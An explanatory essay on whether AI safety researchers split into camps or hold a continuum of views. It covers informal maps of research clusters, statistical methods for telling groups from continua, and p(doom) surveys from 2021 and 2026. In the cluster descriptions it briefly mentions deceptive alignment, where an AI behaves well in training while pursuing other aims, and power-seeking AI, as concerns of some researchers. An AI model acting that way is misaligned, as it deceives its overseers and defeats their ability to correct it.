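# Factions or a continuum: what survey data show about disagreement in AI safety

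## What camps are AI safety researchers said to form?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People in the field work at AI companies, universities, non-profits and government bodies. They disagree about how soon very capable AI will arrive, how likely it is to end in catastrophe, and what anyone should do about it. Both outsiders and the researchers themselves often describe these disagreements as a contest between camps. Survey data can test for camps in the sense of groups whose members give similar answers to many questions, separated by gaps where few people's views fall. The alternative is a continuum, in which views spread along one or more dimensions without such gaps.

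Most of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Surveys define it differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts about systems that beat the best human scientists at STEM research. Dahlgren, in *The spectrum of views on AI safety*, prefers to ask about "transformative AI", which sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A person's timelines are their estimate of when AGI will arrive, which can change by years depending on the definition.

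Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers or users intend. Many people in the field fear that a very capable system with other goals would be impossible to stop. P(doom) is a half-joking name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Dahlgren points out that the number is close to meaningless unless its terms are specified. "Doom" may cover only extinction, or also a gradual loss of human control. People may or may not assume that governments step in. The probability also grows with the length of the period, so someone who answers 10% for the next decade and someone who answers 30% for the century could agree completely.

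### "Doomer" and "prosaic"

"Doomer" came into AI debates from internet slang, where it is one of several mostly unflattering names that rhyme with "boomer". People also use it for those who have given up on the climate. Few of the people it describes chose it. Field treats "doomer" and "accelerationist" as name-calling and a sign that the online debate has turned tribal. Critics apply the word to a whole movement. Salon (2024), for example, published an attack on "the AI doomer camp" for having done more to speed up AGI than the accelerationists had. Its first example was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who is a major donor to the movement, not a researcher. But some AI safety people in Berkeley, California, use the word among themselves without meaning it as an insult. They use it as shorthand for a set of views they associate with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),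 the non-profit where Eliezer Yudkowsky works.

Depending on the definition, nearly all AI safety researchers count as "doomers" or almost none do. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an entry on a question-and-answer site about AI safety, gives three senses of the word. In the mildest, a doomer thinks extinction from AI is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it, a view held by many AI researchers and even heads of AI companies. In a stronger sense, which fits Yudkowsky and others at MIRI, a doomer thinks extinction is highly probable but worth trying to prevent. In the strongest, a doomer thinks extinction is certain and prevention pointless, which hardly anyone in the field believes.

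"Prosaic" alignment researchers build on current machine-learning methods rather than new theory. The label comes from "prosaic AGI", a term the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used in November 2016 for AGI built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10% and argued that researchers should start work on aligning such systems immediately, since they could already describe them. He thought nobody knew how to do it, and he noted that some researchers, especially at MIRI, considered the task probably infeasible. The word was later applied to alignment work and the people who do it.

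The two labels therefore concern different questions, one about how things will turn out and the other about what to work on, and a researcher can fit both. "Prosaic" probably also distinguishes researchers less well than it once did, because the assumption behind it, which Christiano had to argue for in 2016, has become common. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with people in the field from March 2023 to February 2024. Many of them expected the first human-level AI to be a scaled-up and modified relative of the language models of the time, and only a handful thought it would take larger breakthroughs.

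### The informal maps

The most detailed map comes from the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, in a short post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field argues. Copies without his name circulate too. *Five clusters of alignment researchers* describes these groups:

- **MIRI.** They think p(doom) is very high. Their reasons include instrumental convergence (almost any goal gives a system cause to gather power) and deceptive alignment (a system may behave well in training while it holds other aims). Their work looks very different from mainstream machine learning.
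- **Structural risk.** They think doom more likely than not, but they worry about systemic risks and about what happens when many AI systems interact.
- **Constellation.** This group shares its name with a co-working space. Its members are more optimistic than the MIRI and structural-risk people, worry mainly about AI that seeks power, and do more speculative or conceptual work than mainstream machine learning.
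- **Prosaic.** They run experiments, believe that scale drives progress, distrust theoretical arguments and have short timelines.
- **Mainstream.** They are closest to ordinary machine learning, prefer research that would be useful in many scenarios, and typically worry more about misuse of AI than about misalignment.

Ngo's list is odd because it uses different criteria to separate different groups. He ranks the MIRI, structural-risk and Constellation groups by pessimism, but gives no p(doom) for the prosaic and mainstream groups, which differ from the rest in method and taste. He guessed that the five groups were about the same size and warned that any such division is "very lossy".

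Ngo drew a second map in 2026. The occasion was a February survey of people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields, which had drawn the complaint that the organisers mostly invited people with one outlook, "EA/Constellation/Trajan House". (EA is effective altruism, a movement that funds and staffs much of the field, and Trajan House is an office building in Oxford that EA organisations share.) Ngo replied with five clusters that this outlook leaves out: MIRI, Pause AI, academic machine learning, multi-agent or sociopolitical safety, and Anthropic. Counting the outlook he was contrasting them with, that makes six. The two maps line up roughly like this:

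| Earlier list | Central members, according to Ngo | Nearest group in the 2026 comment |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares | MIRI |
| Structural risk | Dan Hendrycks, David Krueger, Andrew Critch | Multi-agent or sociopolitical safety |
| Constellation | Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Holden Karnofsky | The "EA/Constellation/Trajan House" outlook |
| Prosaic | Dario Amodei, Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever | Anthropic, in part |
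| Mainstream | Scott Aaronson, David Bau | Academic machine learning |
| No equivalent | | Pause AI |

Ngo wrote both lists, so their overlap is weak evidence that the groups exist. The differences are more informative. Hendrycks is a central member of the structural-risk cluster in the earlier list, but in the 2026 discussion Ngo names him as the likely leading dissenter from the academic machine-learning cluster. Either Hendrycks's position changed or the boundaries of the clusters did. Christiano isn't in the prosaic cluster, although he introduced the word "prosaic" to the field. The later list also replaces a research style with a company, Anthropic, which Ngo describes as more favourable to racing than the Constellation people. He adds that he isn't claiming any coherent worldview lies behind this.

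The LessWrong user aog divides the field differently. *aog's shortform* describes two scenes as perhaps the most influential. One includes MIRI, LessWrong and campaign groups such as Pause AI, and its members have a high p(doom) and want to pause or stop AI development. The other includes Constellation, the research groups Redwood and METR, and Anthropic, and its members work on prosaic safety techniques and cooperate with the AI companies. This division groups MIRI with Pause AI and Constellation with Anthropic, while Ngo separates both pairs. It also applies "prosaic" to the people whom Ngo had contrasted with the prosaic cluster.

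Readers of that post soon disputed its groupings. One thought that the safety staff at Google DeepMind were at least as close to the Constellation group as Anthropic's safety staff were, and that Anthropic as a whole believed very different things. Another thought it likely that the DeepMind and Constellation people differed more among themselves than the two groups differed from each other. aog agreed that one could draw the clusters at many levels of detail. That reply is reasonable, but it weakens the case for distinct camps, because groups with real gaps between them shouldn't be so easy to merge and split.

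*A simple alignment typology* also has five clusters, ordered by optimism about the fate of humanity, with the sceptics first. If the order is right, it is some evidence against distinct camps, because groups that can be ordered on a single scale may only be labels for ranges of that scale, as "short" and "tall" are for height.

### A spectrum with several axes

Dahlgren starts from the comparison with politics, where people place each other on a spectrum, and asks what the axes would be for AI safety. The answer is five questions, simple enough for a cocktail party, in rough order of importance:

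1. In what year will transformative AI arrive?
2. If governments add no further regulation, what is the probability that AI systems gradually disempower humanity before 2050?
3. Do the main risks come from bad actors who use AI to destroy things or concentrate power, or from AI systems that seek to eliminate humanity?
4. How heavily should the government regulate future AI systems?
5. Should all leading AI companies have to open-source their models?

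Each question has a scale from -1 to 1, and the scales for timelines, disempowerment and threat model are the axes of a three-dimensional plot. The plot shows each researcher as a point, without assigning anyone to a camp.

The third axis is the weakest. It puts misuse at one end and AI takeover at the other, as though worrying more about one meant worrying less about the other, but Ngo's mainstream researchers worry about both. It also leaves out people whose fears are about something else. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, the most common story of catastrophe was takeover by unaligned AI, but some interviewees took a more structural view and stressed threats such as instability and extreme inequality. They would have to answer "neither", which would score zero on a scale from -1 to 1, the same as an even split.

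Axes don't rule out camps either. The points in Dahlgren's plot could form a single cloud or separate clumps. They could also fall along a diagonal line, in which case the three questions would be measuring much the same thing. Dahlgren proposes the questions but doesn't report answers to them.

### Three claims in one word

Some of the confusion comes from the word "camp" itself, which runs together claims that can be true or false separately.

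One claim is that members of a camp share beliefs, so they give similar answers to many questions and outsiders give different ones. Ngo's earlier list is mostly about beliefs.

Another grouping is by workplace and social ties, such as having an office in the Constellation building or working at Anthropic, though people who share an office do not necessarily share a p(doom). aog suspects that ties produce beliefs, because views on AGI look "suspiciously correlated", as if they spread through social networks and popular writing and few people had worked them out alone. In the same post, however, aog says that most people within the two big scenes disagree on many important questions. Ties can also divide the literature even when researchers agree about risk. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a 2022 analysis that grouped texts rather than people,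 found that work on the foundations of alignment was largely disconnected from more applied research.

The last claim is only that opponents have a name for the group. "Doomer" is such a name, and it would still be one if the people it covers agreed only that AI is dangerous.

Surveys mainly test the claim about beliefs. Anonymous questionnaires rarely record who spends time with whom, and people can use a nickname without any data behind it.

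### What the maps predict

If AI safety researchers form distinct camps, a researcher's p(doom) should predict much about their timelines, the threat they fear most and the strategy they favour, and few researchers should mix views from different camps. If their beliefs lie on a continuum, such mixtures should be common and many researchers should hold intermediate views.

Packages of beliefs are only weak evidence of camps. Some beliefs support each other. For example, anyone who thinks that AGI will come from scaling up today's systems has a good reason to run experiments on those systems, whatever their social ties. Answers can also be correlated when views vary along a smooth continuum. A shortage of people with views in between would be stronger evidence of camps.

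The maps also differ on which survey question would separate the camps. aog's map divides researchers by strategy, into those who want to stop AI development and those who want to work with the companies. *A simple alignment typology* divides them by optimism alone. Optimism isn't enough to separate the groups in Ngo's earlier list, because his MIRI and structural-risk groups both put doom above 50% and can be distinguished only by asking how the catastrophe would happen. A survey that asked only for p(doom) could miss the division between them.

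A cluster may also be too small for a survey to detect. If the five clusters were equal in size, a representative sample of 100 would include about 20 people from each. But *Aligning what?*, an entry in a review of research agendas, lists Ngo among the people behind one multi-agent line of work and estimates that it has the equivalent of 5 to 10 full-time researchers. Ngo's multi-agent cluster may be broader than that agenda, but if it isn't, a typical survey would include only one or two of its members, too few for any statistical method to identify as a group.

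People who divide the field into camps could be right about the researchers they name and wrong about everyone else. Ngo defines his earlier clusters partly through central members, and in the 2026 discussion he said he cared more about whether thought leaders were present than about the other attendees. Yudkowsky and Amodei may well hold very different views, with hundreds of less famous researchers spread evenly between them. The most informative survey respondents are therefore those who don't fit any of the proposed camps, such as an engineer at an AI company who puts p(doom) at 70%, or a campaigner for a pause who puts it at 5%.

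## How can survey data tell separate groups from a continuum?

Researchers with short timelines can also tend to have a high p(doom) even if researchers don't fall into two groups. Much of the confusion about camps comes from offering evidence about how answers to survey questions are related as evidence about how people are grouped, or the reverse.

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people with conditions such as depression are a separate group or just the far end of a scale that everyone is on. Meehl (1995), in *Bootstraps taxometrics*, insisted that this is an empirical question that convention or preference can't settle. Most of the methods below come from that debate or from general statistics. They work the same way on opinions about AI, as long as the survey is good enough.

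### Grouping items and grouping people

A survey's raw data are a table with one row per respondent and one column per item (a question or a statement to rate). Some methods compare the columns and others compare the rows.

The correlation between two survey items, r, measures how strongly their answers are linearly related. For each respondent, you subtract each item's average from the respondent's answer and multiply the two differences. You then average these products over all respondents and divide by both items' standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers spread. The correlation ranges from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.

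Principal component analysis starts from the correlations among the items. It finds the weighted sum of items that varies most between respondents, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Factor analysis assumes that one or more unobserved continuous dimensions, called factors, produce the correlations. It estimates how strongly each item reflects each factor, called the item's loading, and treats the rest of the item's variation as specific to that item. Suppose five items all correlate with each other at 0.33. The first component then accounts for 46% of their total variance and correlates with each item at 0.68, while a single factor would have loadings of 0.57. The component's correlations are higher because it also includes some of the variation that the items don't share.

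None of these methods sorts respondents into groups. In *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of paranormal beliefs in The Netherlands*, Kucharský and Visser describe factors as clusters of items, which are distinct from clusters of respondents. A diagram of correlated items, such as Field's network, can look very much like a diagram of factions, but its points are beliefs, not people.

Grouping people means comparing rows. The most familiar method is k-means:

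1. Choose a number of groups, k.
2. Place k centres at random among the respondents.
3. Assign each respondent to the nearest centre, measuring distance across all items at once.
4. Move each centre to the average of the respondents assigned to it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nobody changes group.

Latent class analysis infers each respondent's unobserved class from their answers. It assumes that each class has its own probability of giving each answer to each item, and that answers to different items are independent within a class. The software starts with rough estimates of each class's size and answer probabilities. It then calculates each respondent's probability of belonging to each class, uses those probabilities to revise the estimates, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. Latent profile analysis does the same for continuous answers, with averages and spreads in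 place of answer probabilities.

Because the model assumes that answers are unrelated within a class, it can reproduce correlations between answers only by adding classes. If people lie along a smooth continuum from relaxed to alarmed, their answers will be correlated, and the model will typically divide them into a relaxed class, a middling class and an alarmed class. Three or more classes that differ only in how alarmed they are are therefore weak evidence of separate groups. Classes that cross over, so that one has shorter timelines but a lower p(doom) than another, are harder to explain as slices of one dimension, though two or more dimensions could still produce them.

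### A worked example: two camps and five items

In a hypothetical five-item survey, respondents belong to two camps of equal size, whose averages on every item differ by d within-camp standard deviations. Within each camp, answers follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and are independent of each other, so once you know someone is in the pessimist camp, knowing their timelines doesn't help you predict their preferred strategy.

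Each camp's average lies d/2 from the overall average. This adds d²/4 to the variance of each item (the square of its standard deviation), which was 1 within a camp and is now 1 + d²/4. Any two items have the added d²/4 in common, because camp membership moves both. The correlation is the common part divided by the whole:

r = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4) = d² / (4 + d²)

A moderate correlation between survey items (r = 0.33) is what we would expect from two camps whose average answers differ by 1.4 standard deviations.

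A population with no camps can produce the same correlations. Suppose instead that people vary along one normally distributed factor, and each item has a loading of 0.57 on it. The correlation between two items is the product of their loadings, which is again 0.33. The correlation tables are identical in the two cases, and so is anything computed from them, including the components and the loadings. A published correlation table therefore can't show whether respondents form camps or a continuum.

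Looking at the items one at a time doesn't help much either, because two groups with different averages often make a graph with only one peak. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) proves that an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread has two peaks only if their averages differ by more than two standard deviations. In the American survey data the paper uses, the combined heights of men and women in their twenties have a single peak, although textbooks often describe the heights of men and women together as bimodal, or two-peaked. The men averaged 69.3 inches and the women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.9 and 2.8, so the averages were about 1.8 standard deviations apart.

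Groups of unequal size need a bigger gap. By the same paper's calculations, a 40/60 split needs about 2.4 standard deviations and a 30/70 split about 2.7.

In the formula, d = 2 gives r = 0.5. Two equal camps of this simple kind will produce two peaks on a single item only if the items correlate above 0.5, which is a high correlation for survey questions about different topics.

Adding the items together does much better. Across a sum of five items, the distance between the camps grows fivefold, to 5d, but the spread within a camp grows only by the square root of five, because independent quirks partly cancel out. The camps therefore differ by d√5 standard deviations on the sum. With d = 1.4 that is 3.1, well past the threshold of two. If there is only a normally distributed factor, the sum is normal as well and has one peak. (Before adding, you have to standardise the items and score them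 in the same direction, so that a high number always means more alarm, for example.)

The table shows the pattern for other correlations. The "dip" is how far the curve midway between two equal camps falls below its peaks.

| Correlation between items (r) | Gap on each item (d) | Dip on a single item | Gap on the sum of five items | Dip on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.7 | none | 1.5 | none |
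| 0.20 | 1.0 | none | 2.2 | 4% |
| 0.33 | 1.4 | none | 3.1 | 42% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | none | 4.5 | 84% |
| 0.60 | 2.4 | 11% | 5.5 | 95% |

This test requires individual responses, with one row per person containing all of that person's answers. Unfortunately, researchers usually publish averages, correlation tables and separate bar charts for each question, which leave out the information the test needs.

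The test also assumes that answers are independent within each camp, which is probably not true of real people. Suppose the camps differ by only one standard deviation on each item, and answers within each camp correlate at 0.16 because some members are more alarmed than others. The overall correlation is still 0.33, but the camps now differ by only 1.7 standard deviations on the sum, which has one peak. So a single peak doesn't rule out hidden groups, just as adult height can have a single peak even though men and women differ in average height. It does count against camps in the sense used here, separated by a gap that few people fall into, at least along the dimension that the sum measures.

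### Two models, one set of correlations

A latent profile model and a factor model can imply the same correlations, but the full data can help tell them apart. *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (Halpin, Dolan and colleagues, 2011) shows that this well-known equivalence no longer holds when the two models are fitted to people's actual answers by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed answers most probable. If the data come from one normally distributed factor, a fitted two-class model underestimates how strongly the items vary together. This happens because the model has to fit the whole shape of the data, and data from a single normal factor don't form two separate clusters.

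Two camps and a continuum differ most in the covariances in the middle of the range. (A covariance is the average product of two items' deviations from their means; dividing it by the items' standard deviations gives their correlation.) If there are two camps, respondents whose answers to one item are about average are an even mix of both, so knowing a person's answer to a second item helps you guess their camp and hence their answer to a third. Among respondents with extreme scores at either end, nearly everyone belongs to the same camp, and the second and third items are almost unrelated. In the worked example, with each item's overall variance set to 1, the covariance between those two items is 0.33 halfway between the camps and falls to 0.07 two within-camp standard deviations away. With a continuum, modeled as a single normal factor, it is 0.22 everywhere.

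Both models could also be partly right. *Kinds versus continua* (Borsboom, Rhemtulla and colleagues, 2016) points out that groups and continua are neither mutually exclusive nor the only options. It discusses factor mixture models, which place people in classes and also let them vary continuously, and grade-of-membership models, which combine categories with continuous variation. This doesn't seem far-fetched for AI safety, where there could be a small, tight camp of people who want to shut everything down and many more people spread smoothly over every other position.

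### Why k-means always finds groups

K-means divides the data into however many groups you request, so it can't show that there are none. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) warns more generally that many clustering algorithms produce a clustering whether or not the data are "really" clustered.

Clustering can produce convincing groups even from a single bell curve. K-means with k = 2 cuts the curve at the average, leaving two halves whose averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart, or 2.6 if you measure by the smaller spread inside each half. If someone labeled the halves "optimists" and "pessimists", the difference between them would pass an ordinary significance test. But that test is circular, because the algorithm formed the groups by sorting people on the same answers.

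Several checks are supposed to guard against this, and each has its own blind spot.

The silhouette compares each respondent's average distance to members of their own group (a) with their average distance to members of the nearest other group (b). It equals (b - a) divided by the larger of a and b. It is near 1 for someone deep inside a group and 0 for someone on the border, and analysts often take an average above 0.5 as a sign of real clusters. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle, 2022) simulated data with no groups and found no false positives at that threshold. But the simulations used two uncorrelated variables, which form a round cloud of points, while correlated beliefs form a long, thin one. In the extreme case, where people are spread evenly along a line, cutting the line in half gives an average silhouette of 0.63, which is above the threshold even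 though the line has no gap.

Adding more centres always brings people closer to their nearest centre, so the total distance alone doesn't show how many groups there are. The **gap statistic** compares that total with the total the same algorithm achieves on artificial data scattered evenly over the same range. If real groups exist, the real total should fall furthest below the artificial one at about the right number of groups. Unlike the silhouette, the gap statistic can indicate a single group. But Dalmaijer and colleagues note that it was designed for well-separated clusters, and camps in opinion data surely overlap.

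The **Bayesian information criterion (BIC)** measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each number the model has to estimate, so adding classes doesn't automatically improve the score. A lower score is better. Analysts can also use BIC to compare classes with factors. For five continuous items, a one-factor model estimates 15 numbers and a two-class model with equal spreads estimates 16, so the penalties are nearly equal and the comparison depends mainly on fit. But if the true distribution is a single lopsided hump, two or three bell curves combined may fit it better than one, and BIC may then favour several "classes" that only describe the lopsidedness.

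BIC can also be nearly equal for competing models. *Heterogeneity of borderline personality disorder symptoms in help-seeking adolescents* fitted class, factor and hybrid models to data from the same patients. Models with two and three classes were within 10 BIC points of each other. The best hybrid, with two classes and one factor, had an entropy of only 0.54, where 1 means everyone can be assigned to a class with certainty. Such a model may describe the population well but be of little use for deciding who belongs to which group.

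Hartigan's dip test checks whether scores have more than one peak, without assuming bell-shaped groups or a set number of them. It takes the cumulative curve of the scores, which shows the share of people at or below each value, and finds the single-peaked distribution whose cumulative curve stays closest to it. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the two curves. As *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) explains, the test compares this dip with those found in samples of the same size from a flat, uniform distribution. The flat distribution is used because it comes closest to having two peaks among distributions with only one, so if the dip in the data is larger than nearly all of those in the samples, the data are probably not single-peaked.

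The dip test works on one column of numbers, and the sum of the items is a natural choice. *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) proposes using the distances between all pairs of respondents instead. Well-separated clusters produce many short distances within clusters and many long ones between them, so the distances have two peaks. This method doesn't require deciding which items to add up, but it is much less sensitive. In the worked example, two members of the same camp would be about 3.0 units apart on average and two members of different camps about 4.3, with standard deviations of roughly 1.0 and 1.2. The two peaks would merge into one, so the test on distances would miss camps that are easy to see in the sum.

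*Clustering strategy and method selection* warns that outliers or skew can make data depart from a simple model of "no groups", and that a significant test doesn't validate every cluster an algorithm has found. Rejecting a single bell curve would therefore not be enough to confirm Ngo's five clusters.

### Meehl's taxometric methods

Paul Meehl and his colleagues designed a family of methods specifically to tell categories from dimensions. Ruscio and Wang (2022), in *Taxometric Analysis*, describe the ones in common use:

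- **MAXCOV** uses the covariance pattern described above. It sorts people by one item, slices them into subsamples and measures how strongly two other items vary together in each slice. Ruscio (2015), in *Taxometrics*, explains it with men and women: the covariance is largest in the slice with the most nearly equal numbers of each. A peak suggests two groups and a flat line suggests a continuum. A close relative called MAXEIG uses overlapping slices and all the remaining items at once.
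- **MAMBAC** also sorts people by one item. It then moves a cutting point along the scale and computes, at each position, the difference between the people above and below the cut in their average answer to another item. If there are two groups, the difference is largest near the cut that best separates them. If there is a continuum, the curve sags in the middle.
- **L-Mode** estimates each person's score on the main factor and plots the scores, looking for one peak or two. The five-item sum in the worked example is a crude version of it.

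For a long time researchers judged these curves by eye, so their hopes could bias what they saw. Researchers now simulate two datasets that match the real one in sample size, the distribution of answers to each item and the correlations between items. One is generated from two groups and the other from continuous dimensions alone. The comparison curve fit index then measures which of the two the real curves resemble more, from 0 for a continuum to 1 for categories. Ruscio and Wang recommend averaging the index over several methods and report that treating results between 0.4 and 0.6 as inconclusive removes most errors.

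The change made a large difference to findings in psychology. In *Dimensions over categories*, Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020) collected 317 findings from studies that used the index, and those favouring a continuum outnumbered those favouring categories five to one. After allowing for subject matter, studies that used the index were nearly five times as likely to find a continuum as studies that didn't. Haslam and colleagues conclude that many of the older findings of categories were spurious.

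That record is only a modest reason to start out sceptical about camps, because the findings mostly concern personality and mental disorders. People can pick up opinions from colleagues or blog posts and form groups with opposing sets of views, which probably doesn't happen with anxiety.

Taxometric methods have two drawbacks for studying AI safety. They compare a continuum with exactly two groups, so they can't directly test a map with five or six clusters. They also need a lot of data. Ruscio and Wang recommend at least 300 respondents, with at least 50 people and 10% of the sample in the smaller group, and items with at least four answer options. The groups should differ by at least 1.25 standard deviations on each item, and items should correlate at no more than 0.30 within groups. Strength on one requirement can offset a borderline value on another. The camps in the worked example would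 be far enough apart, at d = 1.4, but a typical survey of AI safety researchers, with 50 to 125 respondents, is too small.

### How many people does it take?

A bar chart of 50 people's answers can't reliably show whether they form separate groups. Schilling and colleagues recount an old demonstration with 12 histograms, each of 50 random draws from a single bell curve. About eight of them appeared to have two peaks. They also describe a 1914 photograph of 175 students lined up by height, which shows two clear peaks even though all the students were men.

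Separate groups can also look like a continuum, though less often when the gap between them is wide. In their simulations, groups of 25 or more people with averages three standard deviations apart usually showed two visible peaks. The worked example, with 50 respondents and a gap of 3.1 standard deviations, just meets this threshold. It would not meet it with weaker correlations or fewer items.

Dalmaijer and colleagues found that whether clustering algorithms detect groups depends far more on the distance between the groups than on the number of people. This distance is measured between the groups' centres, across all the variables at once, and is again 3.1 in the worked example. With 80 people in two equal groups, k-means detected groups 3 standard deviations apart in only 22% of simulations, and groups 4 apart in 98%. A "fuzzy" version, which lets a person belong partly to both groups,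 detected them in 91% at a distance of 3. Mixture models, the family that includes latent class and latent profile analysis, performed about as well as the fuzzy version. K-means is therefore probably a poor first choice for finding camps in a small survey.

These simulations used only two variables. In simulations with 15, none of the raw datasets examined reached a silhouette of 0.5, although all contained two groups. Reducing the 15 variables to two before clustering made some of the groups detectable. Responses to a survey with many items therefore shouldn't go straight into a clustering algorithm either.

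The recommended sample size is 20 to 30 people per expected group. By that standard, a survey of 100 researchers could support a search for three or four camps of equal size, if they were far apart. Small camps are much harder to detect. When one group made up 10% of the population, the algorithms needed a distance of 5 or more between groups. In a survey of 50 people, such a camp would have about five members, too few for any algorithm to identify reliably.

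Small samples also make the correlations underlying this analysis less precise. With 50 respondents, an observed r of 0.33 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.56. In the two-camp model, that corresponds to a gap between the camps on each item of 0.5 to 2.3 standard deviations, which ranges from almost complete overlap to two visible peaks. With 125 respondents, the interval for r narrows to about 0.16 to 0.48, but it still covers most of the range of interest.

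### Coarse scales and careless answers

Many surveys ask for agreement on a scale from 1 to 5, which reduces a range of views to a few categories. The fewer the categories, the more this distorts the results. If two normally distributed opinions correlate at 0.33 and the survey records only whether each is above or below average, the correlation falls to 0.21. In *Taxometric analysis with dichotomous indicators*, Ruscio found that MAXCOV can still work with items that have only two answers, but only with particularly large samples and items that separate the groups well.

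Coarse scales can also create peaks. People who are unsure may pick the middle option, and people with strong views may pick the same endpoint as people with extreme ones. Given enough respondents, the dip test will treat every option on a five-point item as a separate peak. Open-ended numeric questions can produce peaks too, because people round. Schilling and colleagues show the self-reported heights of 77 male students, with a spike at exactly six feet that is too large to be chance. Similarly, many people whose p(doom) is somewhere around a tenth will write 10%, so a peak there may reflect rounding rather than a distinct camp.

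Single items are also unreliable. People asked the same question a month later often give a different answer, because the wording was vague or they hadn't thought about it much. This noise widens the spread within each camp and fills in the gap between them. Suppose two camps differ by 2.2 standard deviations on each item, enough to produce two peaks and a correlation of 0.55 between items. If only 60% of the variance in the answers reflects stable opinion, the correlation drops to 0.33, the apparent gap shrinks to 1.4 standard deviations, and the two peaks merge into one. A survey with one hasty question per topic is therefore biased towards finding a continuum. Asking about each topic several times in different words and averaging the answers reduces this bias.

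### Who gets asked

Surveys of the AI safety community mostly reach people who are already worried about AI. This narrows the range of opinion in the sample, which weakens correlations. If concern about AI correlated at 0.33 with some other opinion among all machine-learning researchers, the correlation would be 0.21 among the more concerned half and 0.14 among the most concerned tenth. A weak correlation in a survey of safety researchers is therefore compatible with a considerably stronger one in the wider field. Similarly, if the whole field were split into worried and unworried camps, a survey that recruited only from the worried camp would find a single group.

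Selection can produce correlations that don't exist outside the sample. If a conference attracts only people who have short timelines, a high p(doom), or both, then any attendee with long timelines must have a high p(doom). Among attendees, long timelines will tend to go with a high p(doom), even if the two are unrelated among researchers at large.

Combining samples carries the opposite risk, the one most likely to produce fake camps. If a survey recruits half its respondents from a safety non-profit and half from a general machine-learning conference, it collects people from two parts of the range and too few from in between, so they can look like two groups even if the whole population forms a smooth continuum. *Categories or dimensions?*, a review of research on autism and related conditions, calls this "artificial admixture". It found a marked risk of this bias in studies that had concluded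 that autism is a distinct category, many of which had recruited patients and comparison subjects separately. The review describes the problem as common and powerful but easy to avoid by design. An AI survey could do this by recruiting everyone from one broad population. Where that is no longer possible, an analyst can at least check whether the gap still appears within each recruitment pool.

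## Do estimates of catastrophe bunch at separate levels?

"Doomer" is a label about p(doom), so if the field has split into camps, the estimates should bunch at separate levels. The most recent survey here that asked for them is the one that prompted Ngo's second map. It surveyed attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small, invitation-only meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In February 2026 the organisers asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 attendees agreed to have their answers published.

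The median answer was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The most common range was 20–29%. The write-up, which Claude Opus 4.6 mostly drafted and the organisers checked, describes "a secondary cluster at 50%+", including nine people at 70% or above.

"Cluster" here describes a bar chart, not the output of an algorithm, and this cluster covers half the scale. Expressed as odds, a p(doom) of 25% is 1 to 3, 50% is 1 to 1, and 95% is 19 to 1. Someone who answers 50% therefore differs from the median respondent (25%) by a factor of 3 and from the most pessimistic one (95%) by a factor of 19, so if this person belongs to a camp at all, it's probably the median respondent's.

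The number of people with high estimates isn't very surprising either. Suppose there are no camps, and opinions follow a single bell curve on a log-odds scale, where each equal step multiplies the odds by the same factor. A curve with the Summit survey's quartiles would put about six of the 59 respondents at 70% or above. The survey had nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Rounding probably helps too, because people who lean neither way or don't know often write 50%.

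Some of the spread may also come from the wording, since two people who expect the same future could give estimates on opposite sides of the supposed gap if they interpret the question differently. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence on it.

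The harder problem is who attended. The critic who had complained that the invitations favoured one outlook guessed that this outlook represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The critic also objected that prominent people had written memos urging more work on human takeovers assisted by AI, and the organisers had put some of those memos on the reading list, before the survey found that attendees wanted more of that work. An organiser replied that the point about selection was fair for an event about existential risk, but that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were prominent and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. One attendee thought that about two and a half of the five clusters Ngo listed as missing were decently represented.

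For p(doom), the selection of respondents matters more than the memos. If the Summit survey included few people from MIRI and Pause AI, a broader sample would have more answers near the top of the range, and perhaps a real second peak. Academic machine-learning researchers would probably add answers below 5%, where the survey had none.

### The 2021 answers, one by one

An older survey is more useful for testing whether estimates bunch, because it comes with the individual answers. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021), Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The people he contacted worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley or the funder Open Philanthropy, or had recently left OpenAI.

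For both questions, respondents estimated the probability that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. In the first, the cause was humanity doing too little technical safety research, and in the second it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. One person gave only ranges, which leaves 43 people to analyse.

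Their answers to the two questions correlate at 0.86, mainly because the questions are so similar. Two equal camps whose members otherwise answered independently would produce this correlation only if the camps were 4.9 standard deviations apart on each question, which would leave almost nobody between them. On the second question, at least, 11 of the 43 fell in between, with answers from 31% to 65%.

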